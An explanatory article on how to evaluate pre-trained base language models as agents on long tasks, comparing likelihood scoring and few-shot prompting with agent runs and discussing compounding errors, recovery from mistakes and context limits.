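# Evaluating pre-trained language models as agents on long tasks

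## Base models, agents and the two customary tests

Given some text, a language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers increasingly run these models as agents, in a loop where the model picks an action, such as opening a file, receives the result and picks again. They usually test how well a model works as an agent late in its training, once it can follow instructions and use tools. Evaluating a pre-trained model as an agent means trying to find this out earlier, when the model can do little except continue a text.

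### What pre-training produces and what post-training adds

In pre-training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make that token slightly more probable. The result is a base model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of models, describes a pre-training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and similar sources. During pre-training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can test each one separately.

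Pre-training does not reward a model for carrying out instructions. A base model treats an instruction like any other text. On the web, a line such as "Explain photosynthesis" often appears in a list of exam questions, so another exam question is a good continuation. Fortune (2022) reported that a user who asked GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get more phrases of the same kind.

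A base model can produce a correct fact without giving a self-contained answer. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly continued with George W. Bush, then ran on through the governor of Florida, John McCain and fragments of a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

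Post-training turns a base model into an agent. Lambert divides it into three parts. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on examples of the desired output. Preference tuning shifts the model toward whole responses that people prefer. Reinforcement learning uses tasks where a program can check the result, and makes successful attempts more probable.

The two phases are no longer clearly separate. The Olmo 3 developers follow the main phase with another 100 billion tokens that include instruction-following data, and still call the result a base model. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe their own model, which has five pre-training stages. Question-answering and instruction data enter at the second stage, and text resembling recorded agent runs enters at the third. A "base model" is therefore a model before post-training,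 but its training data may have included instructions and tool calls.

### The agent loop, on one small bug

Suppose an online shop has a search page that shows 10 results at a time, and a customer reports that a search with exactly 20 results has an empty third page. An agent receives this report, a copy of the shop's code and a few tools. Its run might go like this:

1. It searches the code for the word "page", and the result names a file, `pager.py`.
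2. It opens the file and finds the line `return total // per_page + 1`, which divides, rounds down and adds one. For 25 results that gives 3 pages, correctly. For 20 it also gives 3.
3. It replaces the formula with `(total + per_page - 1) // per_page`, which rounds up.
4. It runs the project's tests. One that used to pass now fails, because a search with no results should still show one page and the new line gives zero.
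5. It edits the line again, to `max(1, (total + per_page - 1) // per_page)`, and reruns the tests, which pass.
6. It submits.

That is seven actions, counting the second edit and the second test run separately. The program around the model, called the scaffold (or harness), carries out each action and appends the resulting text, called the observation, to everything that came before. The full record of the task, thoughts, actions and observations is called a trajectory.

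Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from a company that makes a coding tool, gives the loop a compact formal statement. Write x for the task, a₁, a₂ and so on for the actions, and y₁, y₂ and so on for what the tools return. Then each action is a random draw from the model's distribution given the whole history:

aᵢ ~ π(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁)

Here π is the language model. An action is a string of tokens, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of those tokens, each given the history and the part of the action already written. Before the first test run in the example, the history contains the customer's report, the search and its hit, the opened file, and the first edit with whatever the scaffold returned. The y's come from outside the model. Two models that differ in their second action will therefore have different histories from then on, and an early mistake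 stays in the history for every later step.

A long-horizon task is one that needs many dependent actions before anyone can judge success. The pager bug barely qualifies. Its steps are dependent, since the agent cannot edit the file until a search has found it, but it is short compared with the long tasks Cursor describes, on which an agent might make hundreds of tool calls. A task can be long even if it requires only a small change to the code. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that recurs most in this field, consists of 500 real software issues that an agent must fix so that hidden tests pass. Cursor puts its median change at no more than 10 lines, against 181 in Cursor's own internal benchmark.

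A context-dependent requirement is a condition on the right next action that only the earlier steps reveal. In the example, the rule that an empty search must still show one page is one such requirement. The customer's report doesn't mention it, and an agent can't infer it from general knowledge of Python, because another shop might want zero pages. The test failure in step 4 revealed it, and the second edit is right only if it follows the rule. The file name `pager.py` is a simpler requirement of this kind.

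### Likelihood scoring

The customary tests of base models have no such loop in them. In likelihood scoring, the evaluator takes a question with a few answer options, attaches each option to the question in turn, and reads off how probable the model finds it. The model never writes anything. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, give the standard formula. If an option consists of tokens t₁ to tₘ, its score is

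log P(t₁ | question) + log P(t₂ | question, t₁) + … + log P(tₘ | question, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

Taking logarithms turns a product of small probabilities into a sum. Every term is zero or negative, and the option with the sum closest to zero counts as the model's answer.

Take the question "What should a programmer do after editing a function?" with three options and some invented probabilities.

| Option | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Per token | Per character |
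|---|---|---|---|---|
| run the tests | 0.20, 0.50, 0.67 | −2.70 | −0.90 | −0.21 |
| rest | 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.30 | −0.58 |
| delete the code | 0.01, 0.40, 0.10 | −7.82 | −2.61 | −0.52 |

The plain sum of log-probabilities selects "rest", so the item counts as wrong. The model assigns a fairly high probability to every token of "run the tests", but that option has three tokens and "rest" has one, and each additional token lowers the sum. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes this as the usual problem with raw sums, which tend to favour the shortest option. Dividing by length makes "run the tests" win. The choice of unit still affects the ranking slightly, since "rest" comes second per token and last per character.

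Evaluators differ in whether they divide an option's log-probability by its length in characters, tokens or bytes. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, traces division by characters to the Llama models and EleutherAI's widely used evaluation harness, and division by tokens to the GPT-3 paper. Dividing by bytes or characters makes the score independent of how a model cuts text into tokens. Another method subtracts the option's log-probability after a neutral prompt, such as "Answer:", to correct for options that are probable whatever the question. If "run the tests" scores −9.00 after the neutral prompt and "rest" scores −6.00, the corrected values are 6.30 and 3.70, so "run the tests" again scores higher.

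The methods so far score the full text of each option, without showing the model the competing options. This is called the cloze format. The letter format lists the options in the prompt as A, B and C and compares the probabilities of the three letters as the next token. If these are 0.48 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.12 for C, the answer is A. Each letter is one token, so there are no differences in length to correct for. *Models Know Models Best* (2026), which compares the two formats on 22 models, likens the letter format to the way people take multiple-choice tests. The letter format requires the model to connect each letter with the option it labels earlier in the prompt, which small base models often can't do.

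Qian and colleagues compared test setups by whether scores rose during training, were clearly above chance, and ranked models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. For 13 models of 2 billion parameters, seven trained on Finnish text and six on Norwegian, the cloze format won 76% of its pairwise comparisons with other formats, and the letter format won 20%. For three models of 7 billion parameters or more, the gap narrowed to 61% against 38%, though three models are weak evidence. In one case study, six Norwegian models differed only in their training text, and two defensible setups that used different formats, normalisation and scoring rules ranked them in largely opposite order.

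### Few-shot prompting and exact match

The other customary test, few-shot prompting, does let the model write. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, defines the method. The evaluator gives the model K examples, each a context with its correct completion, then one more context for the model to complete. The model's weights do not change. In that paper K was usually between 10 and 100, because that was how many examples fitted into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. Lambert gives the usual range as 3 to 8 or more.

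For the arithmetic behind the pager bug, a prompt could contain the lines "Results: 25, per page: 10, pages: 3" and "Results: 7, per page: 5, pages: 2", and end with "Results: 20, per page: 10, pages:". The evaluator lets the model write to the end of the line and checks whether the output is the string "2", a method called exact match. An output of "two" or "2 pages" fails unless the evaluator has written a rule to accept it, and Lambert warns that scores can drop sharply when a test's format doesn't match the way a model writes. The solved examples are there largely to prevent this. They show the model what kind of text should come next, which an instruction can't reliably do for a base model.

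Evaluators often combine the two tests by putting solved examples before a multiple-choice question and then comparing the likelihoods of the possible answers. The GPT-3 paper did this, and Qian and colleagues found that five examples worked better than none in 70% of comparisons.

Both tests became customary because they need only what a base model already does, which is to assign probabilities to continuations or produce one. Likelihood scoring also takes little compute and, apart from small numerical differences, gives the same result every time. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than a hundred languages, scores base models by the likelihood of each option and has instruction-tuned models write out an answer. Neither test includes observations that result from the model's own actions.

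### Who needs to know before post-training

The people who choose pre-training data need evaluation results soonest. The largest Olmo 3 model took about 47 days of pre-training and 9 of post-training on a cluster of 1,024 processors, which its developers estimate cost $2.75 million. Repeating that for every candidate dataset would be too expensive, so teams train a small model on each one and keep the dataset whose model scores best. The Olmo 3 developers ran such experiments with models of up to 1 billion parameters, and they note that models trained on little compute tend to score at chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. A poor choice of data is also hard to correct later. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) argue in *APTBench* that altering a model's core abilities after pre-training is very expensive and often works poorly.

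Other teams choose a finished base model to build on. Cursor compared GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 before building Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) calls this a high-stakes decision because teams must make it before spending the money and engineering effort that would reveal a model's agent abilities.

Assessors want to know what someone could make a model do, for instance by training it further once its weights are public. How much they can learn from testing a base model depends on how much post-training adds. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) said that the company's post-training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training. Lambert thinks this view is likely to hold only for light post-training. The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek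 R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 5% of the total compute, and the share has been growing, which makes it riskier for assessors to treat a base model's present score as a ceiling.

These groups want to know how the model behaves as an agent in a scaffold now and how it would behave after post-training, two questions that are easy to confuse. A base model might write the correct edit to `pager.py` but leave out the closing marker that the scaffold uses to recognise an action. The scaffold would then execute nothing and the model would score zero, although a little fine-tuning would probably fix the problem. A second model, with many recorded agent runs in its pre-training text, might format every search, open, edit and submit action correctly and still get the formula wrong. The second model looks like the better agent now, but there is no strong reason to expect it to be better after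 post-training.

Qin, Huang and colleagues study how a base model behaves now, by adapting the scaffold so that the model can continue the log of a run already under way. Yu and colleagues study the model's potential after further training, using methods that don't require the base model to operate a scaffold from a cold start. Cursor was also interested in the later model, and deliberately left coding-agent benchmarks out of its comparison. It had found them less predictive of final performance than its other tests, because reinforcement learning can change long-horizon ability drastically.

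## Where likelihood scoring of answer options misleads

A team comparing base models usually starts from published scores on a few standard tests. The best known is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, which evaluators of base models usually score by likelihood. *APTBench*, by Qin and colleagues, opens by comparing six models that score between 86 and 88 on MMLU but differ by about 30 points on SWE-bench Verified, so a team relying on MMLU could miss a large difference in how well models perform as agents.

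Two other static tests were no better at predicting agent scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GLM-4.5 scored below 80 while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored above 92, yet all three ranked close together on SWE-bench Verified. Scores on EvalPlus, a set of short programming tasks, correlated only weakly with the agent scores.

The comparison is a good reason for doubt, but it doesn't explain what goes wrong. The static scores come from base models, while the agent scores come from instruct versions, which had been through post-training. Two equally good base models could end up 30 points apart on the agent test if one company spent far more than the other on reinforcement learning for coding. Two of the static tests, GSM8K and EvalPlus, require the model to write an answer, so the evidence concerns static tests in general and not only likelihood scoring. Six models also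 scored within two points of each other on MMLU, which makes them hard to rank by MMLU, whatever the other test is.

### Choosing an action and writing one

Likelihood scoring only ranks the options on a list, whereas an agent must generate its actions without one. In the earlier example, "run the tests" ranked first after division by length, but its token probabilities multiply to only 0.067, so a model writing freely would produce exactly those words about once in 15 attempts. Some of the other 14 attempts might express the same idea differently and some might be useless, but likelihood scoring marks the item correct either way.

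The evaluator also helps the model by scoring each token of an option with the earlier tokens already in the context, whether or not the model would have written them. This is called teacher forcing (*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, 2026). A model that would usually open the wrong file can still assign high probabilities to the rest of a command once the evaluator has filled in the right file name.

Recognising a good action seems easier than producing one, but there is little direct evidence of this for agent work. The closest evidence comes from *APTBench*, where Seed-OSS-36B, a base model, chose the right plan for setting up a code repository in 89% of items but wrote the next setup command correctly in only 40%. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 76% and 36%. However, the two sets of items differ in more than whether the model chooses or writes the answer. A plan is less detailed than a command,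 and the benchmark scored commands by exact match, which rejects an equivalent command with its arguments in another order.

How easily a model can recognize the right answer depends on the wrong options. *MastermindEval* (2025), a test based on the code-breaking game, has two multiple-choice versions. One uses random codes as wrong answers, and in the other each wrong answer differs from the solution by one symbol. A random code will often contradict several clues, while a near miss may contradict only one. *APTBench* also has a near-miss task, where the model must pick the faulty piece of code from four overlapping pieces. Guessing would score 25%, and the 14 base models scored between 22% and 34%.

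Recognition can even be the harder task. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in real agent runs, then asked six frontier models to find it. At best, a model found it in 27% of software runs and 32% of terminal runs. Finding one bad step among dozens is much harder than choosing among four options, so these results don't conflict with high multiple-choice scores. But they do mean that a high multiple-choice score can come from weak wrong options as easily as from good judgement.

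### How small errors add up

Suppose a model takes the right step with probability p, steps are independent, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. A model with 95% accuracy per step completes a 30-step task 21% of the time, and one with 99% accuracy completes it 74% of the time.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how long a task can get before success drops to a chosen rate s. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms gives n = ln(s) / ln(p). The last column below uses s = 50% and rounds up.

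| Accuracy per step | Success over 30 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 95% | 21% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 74% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 90% | 693 |

The difference between 95% and 99% accuracy is barely detectable on a static test of 200 questions, where the standard error at 95% is about 1.5 points. Over 30 steps that must all succeed, the same difference in per-step accuracy becomes a 53-point gap in the completion rate. Going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the feasible task length by ten. A test on which good models all score in the nineties therefore poorly distinguishes accuracy levels that lead to very different results on long tasks.

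The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. In their own experiment, accuracy did not stay constant. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words, then supplied one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total, which required no outside knowledge or planning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of an error-free run within 15 turns. A model with constant accuracy would do that badly if its accuracy were about 95% per step, so a test of single steps would have considerably overestimated Qwen3-32B's performance over many turns.

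Recovery has the opposite effect, and it is the most important factor the formula omits. In the pager example, the agent made a wrong first edit but recovered once a test failed. The formula counts that run as a failure from step 3 onwards.

Data from Rahman and colleagues can be used to estimate how much this matters. They collected 2,518 runs and labeled individual steps in the software and terminal tasks. Errors in the software tasks clustered together, with the next step wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% of the time after a correct one. Of the software runs that contained a mistake, 72% still solved the task.

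By a rough calculation from those figures, a 30-step run has about a 40% chance of containing no wrong step (0.97³⁰). About 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run, and if errors at that rate were independent, the chance of a run with no wrong step would be only 23%. If 72% of the runs with a wrong step still succeed, total success is about 83%, far above 23%. But 83% is too high as a forecast, because about 43% of the failed runs in the study had no single decisive mistake, and the calculation leaves them out.

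In the terminal tasks, the error rate after a correct step was 5.3%, not much worse than in the software runs, but only 19% of runs with a mistake ended in success. The same calculation gives a success rate of about 35%. With the recovery rate of the software runs, it would give 77%. Most of the difference between the two kinds of work therefore comes from what happens after a mistake, which a likelihood score could miss even if it estimated step accuracy perfectly.

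Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Agents in software tasks overlooked 76% of their first mistakes in their own reasoning, but failing tests and error messages exposed many of them. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught a mistake in only about one run in seven. Similarly, most agents in *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game for agents, eventually got past explicit errors, often by brute-force retries, but forgot details and final steps when no error message prompted them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, also cites earlier work on reasoning in which models that tried to correct themselves without outside feedback didn't reliably improve and sometimes got worse. Some of an agent's apparent reliability therefore comes from its environment, and no test of the model alone will detect it.

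### Histories that the model did not write

In a likelihood test, someone else has written the context, whereas an agent's history contains its own earlier actions. If the test context comes from a textbook or a successful run, the evaluator learns how the model continues good work, but a real run soon reaches states that no expert would have produced.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors in a model's past answers lower its later accuracy by rewriting those answers. In the word-adding task, they varied the share of wrong answers in the history and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat below its starting level because of the long context. Accuracy fell further as they raised the share of errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

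Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 with a clean history, so size had largely solved the problem of length. But even these models became less accurate when the history contained mistakes. An evaluator who tested only clean histories would have missed this drop in accuracy.

The likely cause is that models are trained to continue text, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a reasonable prediction. This is a concern for anyone testing base models, which have had no training to counteract the tendency, although Sinha and colleagues only tested models that could follow a chat. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may orient a model towards success rather than plausible continuation, or that leaving the models' earlier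 reasoning out of the context may help. Either way, a base model could have this weakness and lose it in post-training.

The controlled experiment tested only addition, so Sinha and colleagues also read through annotated failures from three agent benchmarks to see whether the effect occurs in more realistic work. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that need web search and tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). These figures cover only failed runs, and an agent may repeat a mistake for other reasons, so the controlled experiment is stronger evidence.

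In real work a mistake also changes the environment, for example by altering a file or putting a wrong entry in a database. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) took 319 saved states in which an agent had entered a wrong value into a plan, edited the history, and let another model continue. With a truthful note about the error, the new model got 66% of the remaining entries right, compared with 51% with an empty note of the same length. When they instead rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value, but left the wrong value in the plan, the share of correct entries fell from 50% to 44%.

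A written question can't reproduce this, because it has a history but no plan or database behind it. In the runs that supplied these states, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, and 393 of them had this mismatch, with a wrong value in place after a message had confirmed that the agent had set it. Even this experiment used mistakes that other models had made. An evaluator has to let a model act to find out how it copes with its own mistakes.

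### When the right action depends on earlier steps

A multiple-choice item needs a single correct answer that can be identified from the question. Software requests often don't have a single correct answer or enough detail to identify one. Cursor built its internal benchmark, CursorBench, from its engineers' real coding sessions and compared it with public benchmarks. The median CursorBench request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public sets, yet its solutions change 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10. The agent has more to do with less information, so it must find most of the requirements as it works.

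In one CursorBench task, a program attempts a job up to three times. The user reports that attempts 2 and 3 succeeded, but that the program still ended with a message that it had failed after three attempts because of a cancelled request. The user points to about 35 lines of code and the production logs, and asks for a fix.

The logs contain misleading warnings from unrelated services. Rereading the 35 lines doesn't reveal the fault either, because it arises when a build tool, esbuild 0.20.2, converts the code to an older form of JavaScript. The loop contains a `using` declaration, which releases a resource automatically at the end of each attempt. In the converted code, the variable that records an error belongs to the whole function and isn't reset between attempts. If attempt 1 fails, the variable still holds its error when attempt 2 succeeds, and the generated cleanup code throws that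 error again.

Suppose an evaluator turns this into a likelihood question. If one option mentions the esbuild bug, the model no longer has to think of looking at the converted code, which was most of the difficulty. If the context includes the converted code, the evaluator has already taken the decisive step for the model. If the context includes only the user's report, the report doesn't establish that the esbuild option is correct.

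There is also more than one good repair. A developer could replace the `using` declaration, move the body of the loop into a separate function so that every attempt starts with fresh variables, or change the build settings. If one of these is the reference answer, the model gets no credit for the probability it assigns to the others. If two of them appear among the options, one counts as wrong. Cursor makes the related complaint that public agent benchmarks tend to assume a narrow set of correct solutions, but a benchmark that runs hidden tests can at least accept any code that passes them.

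*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is an extreme case of this dependence, because its tasks require agents to discover hidden rules. In one, an agent moves around a ten-by-ten grid and must work out by experiment how five symbols affect its score and energy. Runs averaged more than 60 tool calls in the standard setting. If a static question listed the results of 50 experiments and asked for the rule, the evaluator would have designed the experiments instead of the agent.

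An agent on a long task also has to decide when to stop, which likelihood scoring doesn't test because each item ends when the evaluator has scored the options. In a task about the genetics of an invented organism, DeepSeek-V3 made about 71 tool calls when Luo and colleagues fixed the number of experiments and about 12 when it could stop at any time, but its score hardly changed. On a different task, working out how a program transforms sequences of letters, Qwen3-235B lost more than six points when it was free to stop. These models are from 2025, and current ones may do much better.

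### Wording, length and letters

The remaining problem is that likelihood scores depend on how the evaluator writes the options, regardless of task length. Researchers have known about this for years but have not fully solved it.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model may well give most of its probability to "bathtub", a good answer that is not on the list. That leaves little for the correct option, "whirlpool bath", which is a rarer phrase, so "puddle" can score higher. The same problem arises when scoring commands, because there are many ways to search a folder for the word "page" and a question will list only one of them.

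The proposed remedy was the neutral-prompt correction from the previous section. Switching the largest GPT-3 model from length-normalised scores to this correction raised its accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 44% to 58%. The same switch lowered its accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, from 77% to 54%.

In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) worked out when competition for probability between an option and its unlisted synonyms can change an answer. The leftover is the probability not assigned to any listed option. If it is smaller than the gap between the top two options, it can't change the result. With 0.55 for "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 for "puddle", the leftover is 0.10 and the gap is 0.20. Even if the whole leftover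 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", adding it would raise "puddle" to only 0.45.

Listing the options in the prompt and adding one solved example usually left little probability on other answers. But some base models, including OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3 model, became substantially less accurate even though they put more probability on the listed options.

In instruction-tuned models, the option letter with the highest probability as the first token can differ from the answer the model writes. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) compared the two. For Llama2-7b-Chat, they differed on 51% of MMLU questions, and accuracy was 35% by the first token and 41% by the written answer. Such a model may begin with "Sure" or refuse to answer, so the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the first position have little to do with its final choice. For three Mistral models, the two answers differed on 9%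 to 15% of questions, and accuracy differed by less than a percentage point.

Scoring answer options by likelihood misleads mostly with chat models. *Look at the Text* (2024) points out that option probabilities made sense for base models like GPT-3 because their free completions were often impossible to interpret. The problem still matters when someone compares a base model with its post-trained version, since a scoring rule that suits the base model may understate the post-trained model's performance.

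Scoring option letters can also mislead because the prompt's wording can change which letter is most probable. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama2-70b-Chat a template whose sample answer was "C", the first-token method picked C on about 85% of survey questions. With a plain instruction to start with a letter, it picked C on 32%. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compared five ways to read off a model's choice, including written answers, the probability of the option's text and the probability of its label, and found that the predictions depended on the method.

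The format used for likelihood scoring can even change how much larger models seem to improve. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) turned each answer option from nearly 89,000 multiple-choice questions into a plain statement, then checked which statement each of 95 models assigned the highest probability. Accuracy by this method rose slowly with model size. It rose steeply when the models saw the question with its options and wrote an answer, so small models often did better by the first method and large models by the second. Ordinary option scoring also uses likelihoods, but the model sees the question and options, and accuracy again rose steeply with size.

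### Why evaluators keep using likelihood

Even if nearly all of these criticisms are right, there is still a case for likelihood scoring early in training, when the alternatives are poor. Its first advantage is that it needs fewer resources. According to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, a question with k options needs at most k calls to the model, and fewer when some options are single tokens. An agent run needs a call for every action, often dozens in total, plus a working environment.

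Likelihood also changes gradually. Suppose that between two checkpoints a model's accuracy per step rises from 50% to 70%. By the compounding formula, its chance of finishing a 30-step task rises from about one in a billion to one in 44,000. On a benchmark of 500 such tasks, the model would almost certainly finish none at either checkpoint. The average log-probability of the right step could rise steadily over the same period, so the developers would know their data was helping.

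Likelihood scoring removes only one source of noise, the random sampling that can make a model write different answers on different attempts. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), a study of bias in language models, ran a likelihood comparison alongside its main test because written answers depend so heavily on the exact prompt. But a different set of questions, or the same questions in another format, can still change a likelihood score by more than the difference between two checkpoints.

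These advantages also hold without exam questions or a list of options. An evaluator can measure the likelihood of an engineer's code, or of the next step in a recorded agent run, with just as little compute, and several newer methods for base models do this.

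## What few-shot examples can and cannot do on a long task

Unlike likelihood scoring, few-shot prompting lets the model generate text. An evaluator can use it to test a base model as an agent by giving complete agent runs as the examples. The model continues the pattern with an action for a new task, and the scaffold executes that action as usual.

### ReAct in a household game and a web shop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave PaLM-540B, a large Google model, example runs in its prompt. People made these examples by solving tasks and typing short thoughts between their actions, such as where in a house a spray bottle is likely to be.

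The household tasks came from ALFWorld, a text game with six types of task, such as heating food or examining an object under a desk lamp. A game can have more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps. For each task type, Yao and colleagues wrote three example runs and built six prompts, one for each ordered pair of runs. They then tested PaLM-540B on 134 new games.

ReAct prompted PaLM-540B with examples that interleave written thoughts with actions. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the model finished 71% of the tasks with the best prompt and 57% with the average prompt. With the thoughts removed from the examples, the best prompt reached 45%. BUTLER, an earlier agent trained on 100,000 expert runs per task type, managed 37%. In WebShop, a simulated online store with over a million products, PaLM-540B needed a single example to buy a fully suitable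 product in 40% of 500 tests. The success rate was 30% without thoughts, 29% for an agent trained on about a thousand human runs, and 60% for human experts.

These are strong results for a model that had seen one or two solved tasks. But the 57% is more informative than the 71% for evaluating a base model, because a score chosen after the fact as the best of six prompts partly reflects luck. The worst prompt scored 48%, so the choice and order of two examples changed the same model's score by 23 points. An evaluator who gave two checkpoints different examples could easily mistake such a difference for progress.

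The examples were also always of the same task type as the game. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested how much this mattered for three post-trained models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Opus. Success fell sharply when the examples came from another task type or had a different goal, even though the rules of the game and most of the actions were the same. A base model probably depends on its examples at least as much, since it can't rely on instructions.

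Agent developers soon had models that could follow instructions. Yao and colleagues got 78% in ALFWorld with a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on instructions, against 71% for PaLM-540B with the same prompts. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) tried ReAct's prompts on eight smaller models, and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B did best, ahead of its base version. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), the ALFWorld agent gets chat instructions, a required format and a list of available actions, but no example of a solved game. Some researchers still include examples, as in *ReCode* (2025), where the ReAct agent's ALFWorld prompt has two.

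### How METR tested GPT-2 and GPT-3

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had to return to few-shot prompting to measure old and new models on one scale. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated each model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. They measured task length by how long skilled people take.

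Most of the tasks in "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" were too hard for the earliest models. The shortest tasks in HCAST, the main set, take a person about a minute, and the RE-Bench tasks, which involve machine-learning research, take eight hours. The researchers therefore wrote 66 single-step tasks that take between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. They used a few-shot prompt for these tasks, which they had developed on a separate set.

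GPT-2's context, the amount of text it can process at once, was too short for METR's agent scaffold. Kwa and colleagues assumed GPT-2 would score zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task, because the far more capable davinci-002 scored zero on them. They used davinci-002 as a stand-in for the original GPT-3, which OpenAI no longer offered.

The assumption is reasonable for METR's purpose, and removing the assumed zeros had a negligible effect on the results. But it means that nobody observed GPT-2 working as an agent, and its time horizon of two seconds describes how it answers one-step questions. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time on some of those questions.

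### The context budget

Early checkpoints of current models have the same difficulty as GPT-2. Suppose an evaluator shows a base model three solved runs of 20,000 tokens each, then lets it work for 30 steps of 2,000 tokens each, including its own text and the observations. The total is 3 × 20,000 + 30 × 2,000 = 120,000 tokens.

That is a small allowance for software work. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues) uses questions of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, built from partly completed bug-fixing runs. ALFWorld uses far fewer tokens, because an observation may be one sentence listing what is in a cabinet.

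Qin, Huang and colleagues trained a model in five stages, with a context of about 8,000 tokens in the first two, 32,000 in the third, 128,000 in the fourth and 256,000 in the fifth. The table below shows how many 2,000-token steps would fit after the examples, ignoring the task description.

| Context | No examples | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 4 steps | doesn't fit | doesn't fit |
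| 32,000 | 16 steps | 6 steps | doesn't fit |
| 128,000 | 64 steps | 54 steps | 34 steps |
| 256,000 | 128 steps | 118 steps | 98 steps |

The planned test therefore cannot be run until the fourth stage, when the developers have already made most of their choices about data. At 8,000 tokens, even one example is too long, and a run without examples would stop after four steps.

An evaluator can shorten the observations, but this may remove a line the model needs. The evaluator can also stretch the context beyond the length used in training, as Qin, Huang and colleagues did for their second-stage checkpoint with a method called YaRN. The score then also depends on how well the model handles unfamiliar lengths. Their model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 10% after the second stage to 27% after the third. The third stage added both recorded agent runs and training on longer texts,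 so the rise can't be credited to either alone.

### When more examples help and when they hurt

Later checkpoints and finished base models can often fit many examples in their context. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which hundreds or thousands of examples gave substantial gains over a few.

Adding more examples can also hurt performance. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) tested models on reasoning problems and found that adding demonstrations to the prompt improved performance at first. As the prompt kept growing, performance fell below that of a prompt with no demonstrations.

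An agent's performance depends on which example runs the evaluator shows it. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) found that selecting example runs to suit the task beat a single fixed run by 20.8 points on reliability across repeated attempts and by 23.2 points on robustness across variations of a task. Each additional run added about 100,000 tokens of processing per task, presumably because the model rereads the example at every step (a 3,500-token example read 30 times comes to 105,000 tokens). Showing short, relevant pieces of past runs at each step also helped, with almost no extra processing.

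Having a program pick a helpful piece of a past run at every step is useful for building an agent, but less so for comparing base models. The score then depends partly on the program and its library of runs. At a minimum, every model in the comparison would need the same library and the same selection rule.

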